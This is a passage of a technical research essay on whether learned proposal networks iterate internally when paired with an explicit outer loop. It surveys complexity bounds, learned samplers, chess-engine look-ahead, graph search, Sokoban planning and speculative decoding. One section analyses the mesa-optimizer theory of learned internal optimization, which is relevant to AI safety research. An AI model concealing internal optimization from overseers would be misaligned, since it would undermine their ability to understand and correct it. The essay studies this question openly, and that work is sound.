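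Nobody has proved the conjecture, or even ruled out that TC⁰ contains all of NP. But if the precision is also fixed, an unconditional limit applies. According to *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026), such transformers, when given extra blank tokens as working space, match AC⁰, a weaker class without threshold gates. Mathematicians proved in the 1980s that AC⁰ circuits can't determine whether a long string contains an odd number of ones.

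Running the same layers repeatedly, called *looping*, removes the fixed-depth limit. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) shows that with blank tokens and a number of loops proportional to (log n)ᵈ, transformers recognize exactly the problems in TCᵈ, where circuit depth grows at that rate. Under standard conjectures, transformers can solve more problems with chain of thought, in which the model writes out intermediate steps and reads them back in. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that with polynomially many steps, a transformer can solve every problem in P, the class that ordinary programs solve in polynomial time. But these steps must run one after another, whereas a looped transformer processes all its tokens in parallel within each loop.

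Looping keeps the iteration inside the network, while chain of thought spreads it over many passes with text in between. A proposal that generates its candidate piece by piece can also spread its work this way. If each bit of the string follows from y and the earlier bits, a shallow network can compute one bit per pass. A depth limit therefore restricts a single pass much more than a whole draw. Neither looping nor polynomially many written steps would make satisfiability easy.

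All these bounds describe how the required depth grows with input length, so we can't use them to determine whether a particular network with, say, 80 layers can handle the queries it will receive.

### Learned proposals for colouring graphs

*Machine-learning-assisted Monte Carlo fails at sampling computationally hard problems* (Ciarella, Trinquier et al., 2023) tested learned proposals on random graphs. Each graph had 250 nodes with an average of 40 links per node, and the task was to sample colourings that gave each node one of ten colours. The target probability of a colouring was proportional to exp(−clashes/T), where a clash is a link between two nodes of the same colour and T is the temperature. In Bayesian terms, the prior is uniform and each clash multiplies the likelihood by exp(−1/T). This factor is 0.37 at T = 1 and 0.0035 at T = 0.177, the *dynamical temperature* for these graphs.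 Below that temperature, the time a chain of single-node moves needs to sample the target distribution grows exponentially with the number of nodes.

They trained a network to colour the nodes in order, with each choice depending on the earlier ones, and used its colourings as proposals in an independence sampler. They first tested the method on a spin glass on a 10-by-10 grid. Each grid point has a value of +1 or −1, and random couplings determine whether neighbouring values tend to be equal or opposite. The sampler accepted nearly every proposal at every temperature. At the lowest temperature where they timed both methods, it produced an independent sample in about 0.001 seconds, compared with 0.12 seconds for local moves. Training took about five minutes per temperature.

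On the colouring problem, every training method failed at low temperatures. One method fitted the network to samples from long local runs, the best training data one could have. At T = 1 this worked with 100,000 samples but not with 1,000. As the temperature fell, the network's colourings had too many clashes and the acceptance rate dropped exponentially, and by T = 0.5 the method had failed.

A second method, *sequential tempering*, avoids the need for such samples at low temperatures. It trains the network at a high temperature, uses the network's proposals to sample at a slightly lower one, retrains, and repeats. It can't proceed once the sampler stops accepting proposals, which happened even with ideal training data.

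The remaining method minimized the reverse KL divergence, which requires no samples from the target. The average number of clashes stayed accurate down to about T = 0.3, but the colourings varied much less than they should have. The sampler accepted many of these proposals but never left the part of the posterior that the network had learned. At still lower temperatures, even the individual colourings were not typical of the target.

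The networks ranged from single-layer models to graph networks that passed information along the links. Larger ones overfitted, and the best had only one layer. Ciarella and colleagues suspect the problem itself is the obstacle, but they don't rule out that a better architecture could work.

Local moves still worked at T = 0.5 and supplied the training samples, so the failure at that temperature does not show that every practical network would fail on this query. Each network was also trained for a single graph. An amortized network would read the graph as input and could, with enough layers, run a different calculation for each one. Its training data would be easy to produce by *quiet planting*, which picks a colouring first and then builds a random graph around it. Ciarella and colleagues used quiet planting to obtain correct samples at temperatures where no sampler could reach them, but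 not to train an amortized network.

Zamponi, one of the four researchers, also co-wrote a 2026 *PNAS* paper whose title claims a "real advantage" for machine-learning-enhanced Monte Carlo in combinatorial optimization. Optimization is easier in one respect, since it needs only one good solution rather than a set of solutions in the right proportions.

### Where learned samplers and local chains each fail

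In *Sampling with flows, diffusion and autoregressive neural networks*, Ghio, Dandi and colleagues (2023) analysed how well such samplers could do if their networks were as good as the best efficient algorithm. A diffusion sampler repeatedly estimates the average clean answer given a noisy version of it. An autoregressive sampler estimates each next unknown given those it has already fixed. Both have to solve a series of inference problems, and a single hard one is enough to spoil the result.

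In the spherical 3-spin model, whose energy depends on random couplings between triples of variables, the best-known efficient estimator is *approximate message passing*. It repeatedly refines its estimates of all the unknowns at once. Its accuracy χ, which is 0 for no information and 1 for an exact answer, changes with each iteration according to

χ_new = s / (1 + s), where s = 3χ² / (2T²) + γ²

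and γ² is the signal-to-noise ratio. At T = 0.64 and γ² = 0.10, for example, iterating from χ = 0 leads to an accuracy of 0.18, although the best possible estimate reaches 0.53. At a slightly higher γ² the lower solution disappears, but a diffusion sampler has to pass through the difficult range to get there. Ghio and colleagues cite a conjecture that no polynomial-time estimator, including any trained network, can do better in this range.

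Local chains don't have to solve these intermediate problems, so they work at lower temperatures. The table gives the lowest temperature at which each method samples efficiently.

| Model | Local chains | Diffusion | Autoregressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spherical 3-spin | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| 3-spin with values ±1 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.76 |

Between these thresholds, a network could in principle sample by simulating a local chain internally. But importance weighting requires the probability of each draw, which the network would have no easy way to compute, so an explicit outer loop with simple local moves is the better choice.

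The order reverses in some inference problems, such as recovering a hidden, mostly zero vector from a noisy matrix. Learned samplers should work whenever the noise is low enough for message passing to succeed. Previous research suggests that local chains need even less noise, because they get stuck among individual configurations, whereas message passing works with probabilities for all the unknowns. A network that matches message passing in a single pass may well do so by imitating its iterations. Diffusion sampling doesn't remove the need for these iterations, since each of its steps may need many rounds of message passing.

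These predictions apply to very large systems in which any variable can interact with any other. Ghio and colleagues don't expect the same exponentially hard range on ordinary lattices, where each variable interacts only with its neighbours.

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) had more success on such a lattice. In *Universal sampling of spin systems across quenched disorder*, they trained a transformer to sample two-dimensional spin glasses that were not in its training data. One part of the network processes all the couplings once per problem, and another generates the spins in small patches. Sampling became less efficient as the temperature fell. A network trained on 12-by-12 lattices also did worse on larger ones, although it still beat a simple approximation that ignores correlations. Continuing the training on progressively larger lattices gave accurate results up to 48 by 48 at T = 1. The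 method was efficient enough to average over a million different problems per setting and locate a known phase transition. Amortized proposals can therefore save a lot of computation, at least on a type of problem that Ciarella and colleagues chose as their easy case.

### The queries that reward internal iteration

Whether a query creates pressure for internal iteration depends on how much iteration it needs and how much the network can hold.

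| Type of query | Examples | Effect of more computation inside the network |
|---|---|---|
| Needs no iteration | The coin; the reversed string; the random walk with a known endpoint | None, since a short calculation already gives the posterior |
| Yields to iteration that fits in the network | A string whose bits follow from one another; message passing at low noise | Large, since the proposal gets much closer to the posterior |
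| Defeats any affordable network | A long one-way function; the hardest formulas; probably large colouring problems below the dynamical temperature | Small, since the proposal remains far from the posterior |

As in the brute-force problem of the previous section, the loss rewards some internal search on queries the network cannot solve, but the proposal remains useless. If g is a one-way function on 256 bits and blind search is the best available method, a million internal tests would only reduce the divergence from 177 nats to 163. The loss can reward a network for doing most of the inference itself only on the queries in the middle row.

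The boundaries depend on the network. A few more layers may be enough for a network to handle a list of a thousand rearrangements that it couldn't handle before. Larger and deeper networks move more queries up into the middle row, so the pressure can increase as networks grow.

This also changes how the objection about typical queries applies to premise 3. The argument needs iteration that fits in the network to lower the loss on enough training queries. Typical queries don't have to be NP-hard, and the argument would be weaker if they were, because no network could then do much about them. None of the hardness results shows how many queries benefit from this kind of iteration in practice, and developers partly decide this when they choose the training distribution. A small share could be enough. If learning to iterate lowers the loss by 14 nats per query on 1% of training queries, it lowers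 the average loss by 0.14 nats, even if the other 99% need no iteration.

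## Whether networks trained as proposals iterate internally

Iteration may lower the loss on some queries, but gradient descent can find shortcuts that do nearly as well on the training data, so what trained networks compute is an empirical question. Most of the evidence comes from networks that play chess, solve puzzles or find paths through graphs, where researchers know what a correct intermediate step looks like.

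### Refinement, search and planning

Discussions of what happens inside networks often run together three kinds of computation, each of which can occur without the other two.

| Computation | Example without the other two | Observation that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative refinement: computing an approximate answer and improving it repeatedly | Message passing, which updates its estimates of all the unknowns in rounds | An intermediate answer that improves from layer to layer, where altering it changes the later ones |
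| Search over alternatives: computing several candidates and choosing between them by some test | Testing a fixed number of random strings side by side and returning one that works | Several candidates represented in the same pass, where damaging one makes the others more probable |
| Planning towards a goal: choosing the present output by its later consequences | The random walk with a known endpoint | Later steps represented in the network, where altering them changes the present choice and changing the goal changes them |

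The objection to the outer loop is about iterative refinement. Evidence that a network looks ahead supports this objection only indirectly, because looking ahead doesn't have to involve refinement. It can be as simple as the count and division that guide the random walk.

Researchers use two main kinds of test. A *probe* is a small classifier trained to read some quantity, such as a future move, from the network's internal activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it, and a powerful probe may compute the answer itself. A common control is to train the same probe on a network with random weights. *Interventions* test whether the network uses the information. In activation patching, researchers replace some activations with those from a slightly different input and measure how the output changes. In ablation, they set activations or connections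 to zero.

### A prediction about built-in search

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) examines when training would produce a *mesa-optimizer*, a network that itself runs an optimization algorithm. It searches possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective it represents explicitly. Mesa-optimization is a narrower idea than internal iteration, since message passing would not qualify.

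They use a simple model to explain when training favours such networks. Suppose the training tasks come in N varieties, each of which needs a different strategy. Training has a total of P bits of optimization to spend, where one bit halves the set of remaining options. A network that can do x bits of optimization on each task as it arrives takes f(x) bits of training to produce, and the rest goes into tuning its behaviour for the N varieties separately. The best x maximizes

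(P − f(x)) / N + x

If each bit of internal optimization takes ten bits of training, for example, then f(x) = 10x, and the best x is zero when N is below 10 and as large as possible when N is above 10. Varied tasks therefore favour internal optimization. This applies to an amortized network, which has to handle many different queries.

In a short passage on "hard-coded optimization", Hubinger and colleagues suggest that building an explicit outer search loop into the system, such as Monte Carlo tree search, "might decrease the benefit of mesa-optimizers", because it leaves less optimization for the network to do. They argue for this from theory and offer no experiment.

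The prediction doesn't follow from their own formula. If an outer loop contributes y bits to every task, the total rises by y whatever x is, so the best x stays the same. The benefit of internal optimization shrinks only if additional bits become less valuable once the loop has contributed its own. This happens when the objective scores the result of the whole outer loop, where the reward for a better proposal falls in proportion to the number of samples. Paige and Wood's loss scores the proposal alone, so the loop doesn't make additional bits less valuable. The prediction therefore depends on whether developers train the network on its own output or on the output of the whole system.

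### The move network in a chess engine

Chess engines of the AlphaZero type are the closest well-studied case of a network trained to make proposals for an explicit search. In Leela Chess Zero, the strongest neural chess engine, a policy network assigns a probability to each legal move in a position. A tree search then explores the moves, visiting those with higher probability more often, and uses a second output of the network to predict who will win from each position it reaches. The engine plays the most visited move. The policy network is trained to minimize the cross-entropy between its probabilities and each move's share of the visits.

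This is Paige and Wood's loss with the search's visit shares in place of the posterior. It penalizes the network's errors even when the search would later correct them, and a network with zero excess loss would reproduce the result of the whole search in one pass. Premise 2 therefore applies to chess almost unchanged.

The resemblance is otherwise loose. Visit shares are not posterior probabilities, and with more search they concentrate on the best move. Tree search has no importance weight or acceptance rule that makes its result right on average for almost any proposal. The target also changes during training, because a better network improves the search. Because the opponent chooses every second move, a position's value depends on the best reply, not on an average over continuations. The policy network most resembles the learned proposal of Ou and colleagues, which also proposes one step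 at a time towards a target that includes look-ahead.

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied the policy network of one version of Leela without the tree search. The network has 15 layers and 109 million parameters, and learned from the search results of an earlier model. It treats each of the 64 squares as a token, so researchers can examine what it stores about each square. Jenner and colleagues started from 900,000 puzzles with a single winning move and kept the 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker version did not. Below, the first move is the player's, the second is the opponent's reply, and the third is the player's next move.

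In the patching experiment, the researchers made a small change to the board that altered Leela's preferred move but had little effect on the weaker network. They then copied activations from the altered position into the original one, one square at a time. In layer 10, patching the square where the third move would land reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding the altered square and the first move's landing square, the largest effect from any other square averaged 0.55, which would lower 50% only to 37%. The altered square had the most effect in the early layers, the third move's landing square in the middle layers, and the first move's landing square in the late layers.

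An attention head in layer 12 seems to carry information from the third move back to the first. Setting one of its connections to zero, out of about 1.5 million attention values in the network, reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Other heads follow the legal moves of particular pieces. Jenner and colleagues took the heads for the piece about to move to the third move's square and cut the connections leading out of that square. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles. Cutting the corresponding connections in heads for other pieces had little effect. A probe predicted the landing square of the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on a network with random weights.

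The interventions are good evidence that Leela looks ahead on these puzzles, even though it was trained to work with an external search. They don't show how often it does so in ordinary positions, because Jenner and colleagues selected hard ones. The researchers also say that their results are not evidence of search, because they tested only a single line of play, and that they don't know the exact algorithm Leela uses.

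Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the analysis to longer sequences and to positions with two good options. Probes detected information about the fifth and seventh moves, though accuracy fell with distance and was low for the seventh. The head in layer 12 also responded to later moves when the squares involved formed the right pattern.

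For the second question, Cruz used 609 puzzles in which the network gave each of two lines a probability of about one half. Disrupting the first move of one line made the other more probable, as expected of any network that must divide its probability between them. Disrupting a line's third move often had the same effect, which suggests that the network's probabilities depend on where both lines lead. This satisfies the table's test for search, at least for two short lines. But the mechanisms vary a lot between types of position, and in puzzles where the first two moves land on different squares, no single head mattered much. Cruz says the experiments can't settle whether this is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

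### Correct moves that the output discards

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) looked at how Leela's preferred move changes from layer to layer. They passed the activations after each layer directly to the output stage, which gives the moves the network would choose if it stopped there. They then let these truncated networks play each other.

| Stopped after | Rating |
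|---|---|
| Input only | 351 |
| Layer 5 | 993 |
| Layer 10 | 1,082 |
| Layer 12 | 1,356 |
| Layer 13 | 1,670 |
| Final layer | 2,268 |

Playing strength improves with depth, as iterative refinement would predict, but it barely changes between layers 5 and 10, and more than half of the total gain comes after layer 11. Move rankings in the middle layers are almost uncorrelated with the final ranking, and the probabilities don't become more concentrated with depth. In one example, the top-ranked move is first a queen move, then a capture, then a check, then a quiet rook move, and only at the end the winning knight sacrifice. This looks more like a series of different rules of thumb than repeated improvement of one answer. The network could still be refining something that the output stage can't read until the late layers.

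The layer-by-layer view also showed that the network sometimes favors the winning move in a middle layer but outputs a different one. Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, some of them checkmates in two, compared with 23,601 solved puzzles selected by the same rules. Jenner and colleagues' tests gave similar results on the forgotten puzzles, with somewhat smaller effects. Patching and ablation showed that the future moves still influenced the output, and the probe identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on the solved puzzles. In 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the correct move still ranked first just before the last step of the last layer.

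The cause seems to be a learned preference for safe play. Of the forgotten puzzles, 87.3% involve a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network replaces the solution with a quiet move. When Sandmann and colleagues altered the activations in layer 13 so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same kind of change raised the share solved from 88.6% to 92.4%, although the network failed some puzzles it had solved before.

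To check whether the training target caused the forgetting, they also ran the training search on each forgotten puzzle. On average, it gave 93.1% of its visits to the correct move, so the loss would have rewarded the solution if these positions had come up in training, but they probably hadn't. Cautious play works well in most games, and the network played cautiously here even though its own look-ahead indicated a different move.

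A proposal network can therefore do some of the inference internally and still propose badly. With enough search, the full engine solves the puzzles that the network solves in an earlier layer but gets wrong in its output, though it needs more search than it would with a policy read from the second-to-last layer. Developers can't assume that look-ahead found inside a network determines its output, or treat a poor output as evidence that look-ahead is missing.

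### Chess without search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained a network to choose chess moves without the outer loop. They had Stockfish, a conventional chess engine, spend 50 milliseconds evaluating each legal move in every position from 10 million human games, which would take one computer about 8,864 days. They then trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict these evaluations. To choose a move, a program runs the network once for each legal move, about 30 times per position, and picks the move with the highest predicted evaluation.

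The program reached a grandmaster-level blitz rating of 2,895 against people on the website Lichess. Ruoss and colleagues also compared it with AlphaZero and Leela, with and without their tree searches. The ratings below come from a separate tournament between programs, so they aren't comparable to the Lichess rating.

| System | Puzzles solved | Tournament rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, policy network alone | 56.1% | 1,777 |
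| AlphaZero, 400 search simulations | 95.6% | 2,470 |
| Leela, policy network alone | 88.6% | 2,292 |
| Leela, 400 search simulations | 99.6% | 2,858 |
| Transformer trained on Stockfish | 95.4% | 2,299 |
| Stockfish, 50 ms per move | 99.8% | 2,711 |

Amortization captures much of what the search achieves, but not all of it. The transformer is still rated 412 points below the engine it learned from, and Ruoss and colleagues conclude that perfect distillation remains out of reach. Tree search adds 566 points to the rating of Leela's policy network, so Leela with search should score about 96% against the network alone. Even with a very good proposal, then, an outer loop can contribute a great deal.

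Hubinger and colleagues wrote that an agent without built-in search would plausibly have to learn something like tree search to play chess well. Strong play alone can't show whether Ruoss and colleagues' transformer did. Only 1.3% of the puzzle positions were in its training data, so it didn't memorize the answers, and Ruoss and colleagues infer that it learned an approximation of Stockfish's search-based evaluation. But good rules of thumb would also work on new positions.

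Leela's policy network was trained for use with a tree search and the transformer for use without one, and their ratings in the table are almost the same. This comparison is not a reliable test of the prediction about built-in search, because the networks also differ in size, training data, inputs and training method, and ratings don't measure how much look-ahead each network performs internally.

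### Finding paths through graphs

Graph problems are simple enough that researchers can identify the whole algorithm a network learns. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov and colleagues (2024) gave small transformers a list of one-way links between points, a start and a goal, and trained them to name the next point on a path to the goal. If several paths led there, they picked one at random as the training answer. The loss is therefore lowest when the network gives each point the probability that it comes next on a randomly chosen path, so the network is a proposal for the first step of a path drawn from the posterior.

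The training examples determined what the networks learned. In ordinary random graphs, the goal is usually only one or two steps away, and a network trained on them did badly when it had to look further. Saparov and colleagues then built examples that required up to 20 steps of look-ahead and that simple shortcuts could not solve. A six-layer network trained on these was almost perfect on all three types of test graph.

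To find out how the network worked, they disturbed individual attention connections and traced which ones the answer depended on. For each point, the network stores a set of the points found so far to be reachable from it. Each layer merges overlapping sets. If the set for 1 contains 3 and the set for 3 contains 5, the next layer can add 5 to the set for 1. The sets can double in size at every layer, so the number of steps the network can search grows exponentially with depth. They found this algorithm in the trained networks but not in one with random weights.

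The network iterates within a single pass because each layer applies the same kind of operation to the previous layer's results. It also searches, exploring from every point at once and then picking a next step that leads to the goal. This supports premise 4 more directly than the chess results do, although in much smaller networks.

However, with eight layers, the chance that training succeeded became vanishingly small as the graphs grew. Eight doublings could in principle cover 256 steps, so depth was probably not the obstacle. Making the networks larger didn't reliably help. Saparov and colleagues also tried spreading the search over many passes, with the network naming one step at a time. This needed only three or four layers, but the networks still struggled on larger graphs. The researchers suggest that a curriculum of gradually harder problems, looped transformers or much larger models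 might do better.

*Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu et al., 2025) explains one way training can miss the algorithm. The task is to say which pairs of points in a graph are connected. In a simplified transformer, each layer can triple the distance over which the network detects a connection, so L layers can handle distances up to 3ᴸ, a limit the paper calls the network's capacity. One part of the weights combines short paths into longer ones, while the other ignores paths and predicts that two points are connected if both have many links.

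Ye and colleagues prove, for weights with a certain symmetry, that training on graphs within the network's capacity strengthens the part of the network that combines paths and weakens the part that guesses by counting links. If a significant share of the training graphs exceeds that capacity, the guessing part grows instead, because combining paths misses distant connections in those graphs and counting links lowers the loss.

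Their experiments with standard transformers agree. A two-layer network trained on random graphs of 20 points was almost perfect on new graphs of the same kind. On graphs made of two separate chains of ten points, its accuracy fell to nearly zero, even though connected points in these graphs are at most 9 steps apart, which is within the capacity of two layers. When Ye and colleagues removed the overly difficult graphs from the training data, both kinds of transformer learned the algorithm.

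This qualifies the claim that iteration might be worth learning even if it helps on only a small share of queries. Queries that are too hard for the network can teach it shortcuts that replace the iterative solution on easier ones. Training a proposal on a mixture of solvable and hopeless queries may therefore produce less internal iteration than the average loss suggests.

Networks can also learn shortcuts instead of the exact method on tasks where that method is simple. Sandmann and colleagues cite 2025 work by Nikankin and colleagues, which found that language models do arithmetic with a collection of heuristics rather than a general algorithm.

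### Plans in Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and can't pull them back, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues studied a recurrent network, which carries information from one move to the next. They found a representation of the plan that predicts the network's actions about 50 steps ahead and causally influences them. The plan becomes longer and more accurate over the first few steps of a level.

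An answer that improves over time and controls what the network does later nearly fits the definition of iterative refinement. Because the plan concerns future moves, it also counts as planning. At the start of some levels, the network moves in circles, which allows more computation before it commits to a push. Taufeeque and colleagues show that training rewards this. They also got the trained network to work on much larger puzzles than it had trained on.

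*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) and *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) also analyse planning in Sokoban networks. According to Sandmann and colleagues, this research shows that the planning circuits causally affect the output. "Model-free" means that the developers didn't build in a simulator of the game or a search procedure. Networks can thus learn to plan without an outer search, as in Sokoban, or learn to look ahead when they are used with one, as in Leela.

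A recurrent network, however, computes over many passes, and its memory allows the plan to develop across them. The Sokoban results are therefore weaker evidence about a proposal that gets one pass per query and keeps no memory between queries.

### Networks trained on posteriors

TabPFN, a transformer for tables, is closer to the amortized networks that the objection is about than the networks discussed so far, which learned moves and paths. It is a *prior-data fitted network*, which means its developers draw many artificial data sets from a prior and train it to predict hidden labels from the rest of each table. Its loss has the same form as Paige and Wood's, but the target is the posterior probability of a new label, averaged over all explanations of the table, rather than the posterior over the explanations themselves.

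*TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) reports that the network builds its answer over several layers with different functions, and that linear probes can read intermediate results from its activations. The solution's content is present early. Later layers mostly convert it into the form the output stage needs, and layer 7 is particularly important for this. These findings concern what probes can read, and the paper leaves interventions to future work.

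*Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) intervenes on a later version, TabPFN-2.5, using patching and ablation. On two synthetic data sets, removing one attention head had a much larger effect than removing any other. The effect peaked at a different layer in each task. The paper says it is, to its authors' knowledge, the first causal study of this kind for a tabular network. Finding the important components doesn't by itself show whether they refine an answer repeatedly.

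Other results suggest that these networks may not need much depth for many predictions. *Mechanistic Evidence for Spectral Structures in Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2026) cites Rezaei Balef and colleagues' study of six tabular networks, in which trained readouts could recover the predictions from early layers. The later layers were largely redundant for this purpose. The same paper warns that an expressive probe can learn the target itself. If the readouts did part of the computation, the networks may need more layers than these results suggest.

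Early answers are the opposite of the pattern in Leela, where layer-by-layer ratings show most of the strength appearing near the end. This is possibly because many table problems are easy. For instance, fitting a straight line to a few points takes only a short calculation, so the network can reach a low loss without iterating. A better test of premise 3 would use posteriors known to need many rounds of computation and check whether the useful depth increases with the number of rounds.

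### The same network with and without a loop

Testing Hubinger and colleagues' prediction requires training the same network under both conditions. Comparing Leela with the Sokoban networks can't test it, because their games, architectures and training methods all differ. Adding a sampler after training can't test it either, because the sampler wouldn't change the network's weights.

In chess, one could train several copies of a policy network on the results of the complete engine, giving each copy a different amount of tree search, and train another copy to play alone. All the copies would need the same starting positions and number of training steps. If explicit search reduces the benefit of internal look-ahead, disrupting the third move's square should have a smaller effect in the copies that trained with more search. One more copy could be trained in the usual way, to match the search's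 visit counts. It should look ahead as much as its size allows, because it is trained to predict the result of the whole search.

For samplers, the equivalent experiment would compare Paige and Wood's loss with an objective that scores the average weight of K draws, for several values of K. It could use strings whose bits follow from one another in a known number of steps, so that the experimenter controls how much iteration each query needs. Since optimizers that rescale their steps can offset the weaker reward at large K, some versions of the loss should also penalize computation inside the network.

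## Which limits on a proposal would keep iteration outside it

Developers can limit the proposal so that it has little room for internal iteration, or little to gain from it, whatever training favours. Two versions of the 20-bit problem help compare these limits. In the easy version, a known rule applied to the earlier bits of x determines whether each bit of x is the same as the corresponding bit of y or flipped. Working out x takes 20 steps in sequence, assuming the rules allow no shortcut. In the hard version, the best method is to try one string after another. As before, the outer loop can check only complete strings unless stated otherwise.

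### Few layers

A shallow network without recurrence or written-out reasoning can take only a few steps in sequence. If it can take five steps and follows a single candidate, it can compute five bits of the easy string. It has to guess the other 15, so the outer loop needs 32,768 draws on average.

A network can still do some of this work in parallel. Each rule depends only on earlier bits, so a network that already has a candidate can check all of its bits at once. It can try the 16 possible values of the next four bits side by side and keep the one that obeys the rules. Five such stages find the whole string. In general, s stages with 2ᵇ candidates each find s × b bits. A single stage would need about a million candidates, so width can replace depth, but the width needed grows exponentially with the number of bits found per stage. Some problems need less width. For example, the graph-search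 networks in the previous section could double their reach with every layer.

A depth limit therefore needs a width limit too. The depth limit must also cover the whole draw, including every call if the network writes the string bit by bit. Under these two conditions, depth is the only limit in this section that excludes long iteration by construction, because a five-layer network can't refine an answer 20 times.

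### Few parameters

A limit on parameters restricts iteration only when combined with a limit on computation, because a search procedure takes little space to write down and a looped network can apply the same weights any number of times. A table of answers to the 20-bit problem takes about 21 million bits, far more than the rules of the easy g might need. A tight limit on parameters may therefore rule out memorized answers before it rules out an iterative algorithm.

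Restricting a network can even improve its proposals. In *Amortized Inference Regularization*, Shu, Bui and colleagues (2018) trained variational autoencoders on small image collections and made the inference network smoother, so that similar images received similar proposals. One method added noise to the network's input, and another capped the size of its weights. For test images of handwritten digits, the table gives the gap between their log-likelihood and the bound the network achieves. With one sample, this gap is the reverse KL divergence between proposal and posterior.

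| Inference network | Gap with 1 sample | 8 samples | 64 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger | 11.3 nats | 8.0 nats | 5.9 nats |
| Standard | 8.5 nats | 6.1 nats | 4.4 nats |
| Standard, with input noise in half of the loss | 6.3 nats | 4.5 nats | 3.0 nats |

The larger network did worst because it overfitted the training images. More pairs can always be simulated to train a proposal, so restricting the network probably wouldn't bring the same benefit there. The model of the images was also learned together with the network, so the restriction may have made the posteriors easier to approximate. On a collection of handwritten characters from many alphabets, the one-sample gap was slightly larger with input noise. The review *Amortized Variational Inference* (2022) explains that too little capacity makes the approximation worse and too much harms generalization.

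Shu and colleagues also prove, under certain assumptions, that drawing more importance samples weakens the effect of the restriction. In their experiments, models with 64 samples could be restricted much more strongly before their performance fell. The outer loop can therefore partly compensate for a limited proposal.

Smoothness constrains the network's output more than how the network computes it. In the easy problem, changing the first bit of y can change every later bit of x, so a smooth proposal can't be accurate for every y. But the network could still iterate to compute a smooth output.

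### A small drafter with an exact test

Speculative decoding shows how small a proposal can be when the check is strong. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022), in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, use it to speed up large language models. A small draft model proposes γ tokens in a row, and the large model then computes its own probabilities for all of them in one parallel pass. If p is the large model's distribution for the next token and q the drafter's, the program accepts a drafted token x with probability

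min(1, p(x) / q(x))

At the first rejection, the program discards the remaining drafted tokens and draws a replacement with probability proportional to max(0, p(x) − q(x)), where p is the large model's distribution and q is the drafter's. If it accepts every drafted token, it draws one more from the large model. The resulting text has exactly the large model's distribution, whichever drafter the program uses.

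Suppose the large model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the drafter gives them 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1. The program always accepts the first and third tokens, and accepts the second 60% of the time. It rejects 20% of drafts overall and replaces each with the first token, the only one the drafter proposes too rarely. The output then matches the large model's probabilities.

The acceptance rate is the sum of min(p(x), q(x)) over all tokens, here 0.8. If every draft has the same independent chance α of acceptance, the expected number of tokens per check is

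(1 − α^(γ+1)) / (1 − α)

With α = 0.8 and four drafted tokens, this gives 3.36. If each drafter pass takes a fraction c of the time of a large-model pass, the speed-up is 3.36 / (1 + 4c), or about 3.2 when c is 1%. Drafting reduces waiting time but not arithmetic, because the large model also processes the drafts that the program discards.

Leviathan and colleagues usually got the best results with a drafter about a hundred times smaller than the large model. Even a table of which word tends to follow which had an acceptance rate of about 0.2 in translation, enough for a 1.25x speed-up. *Accelerating PayPal's Commerce Agent with Speculative Decoding* (2026) cites acceptance rates of 0.53 to 0.82 for various drafters with T5-XXL, an 11-billion-parameter model. According to *Inference economics of language models* (2025), an acceptance rate of 0.8 would let a provider raise the throughput of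 Llama 3 70B by 66% at a fixed cost per token, and double the throughput of the 405B version.

*Beneath the Tokens* (2026) still uses the same formula, applying it to a dedicated drafter. Its worked case has two drafted tokens, which would give 2.44 tokens per check at 80% acceptance. However, *Teaching Diffusion to Speculate Left-to-Right* (2026) notes that acceptance rates typically fall at later positions in a draft, and *The Disparate Impacts of Speculative Decoding* (2025) finds consistent disparities in the speed-up. With four drafted tokens, text with a 95% acceptance rate gets 4.5 tokens per check, compared with 2.3 for text with a 60% rate.

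The trade-off between drafting time and acceptance rate favours a small proposal. Suppose a drafter ten times as slow raised the acceptance rate from 0.8 to 0.9, with c rising from 1% to 10%. If each drafter used its best draft length, the speed-up would fall from 4.2 to 3.4. A bad draft wastes little time because every check yields at least one correct token.

Speculative decoding works because the large model supplies the correct distribution for each next token. A posterior sampler has no such reference. Its outer loop can score a finished candidate, but the correct distribution for the next piece depends on the optimal twist. Without checks along the way, a 200-token draft with an acceptance rate of 0.8 per token would be accepted in full about four times in 10²⁰. Speculative decoding keeps the proposal small by leaving the difficult computation to the checker, but when the checker is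 a large neural network, moving the computation there makes it no easier to inspect.

### A view of only part of the problem

Restricting what the network can see gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on how the network computes. Suppose y also has 20 bits and the proposal sees only ten of them. For a typical query, 1,024 strings fit what it sees equally well, so even an ideal network needs 1,024 draws on average. More generally, if the correct distribution of x depends on c and d but the network sees only c, the smallest possible average divergence is the conditional mutual information

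I(x; d | c)

which measures how much d reveals about x once c is known. In the 20-bit example it is 6.9 nats. The network could still iterate on the part it sees, but no amount of iteration would bring the loss below this floor.

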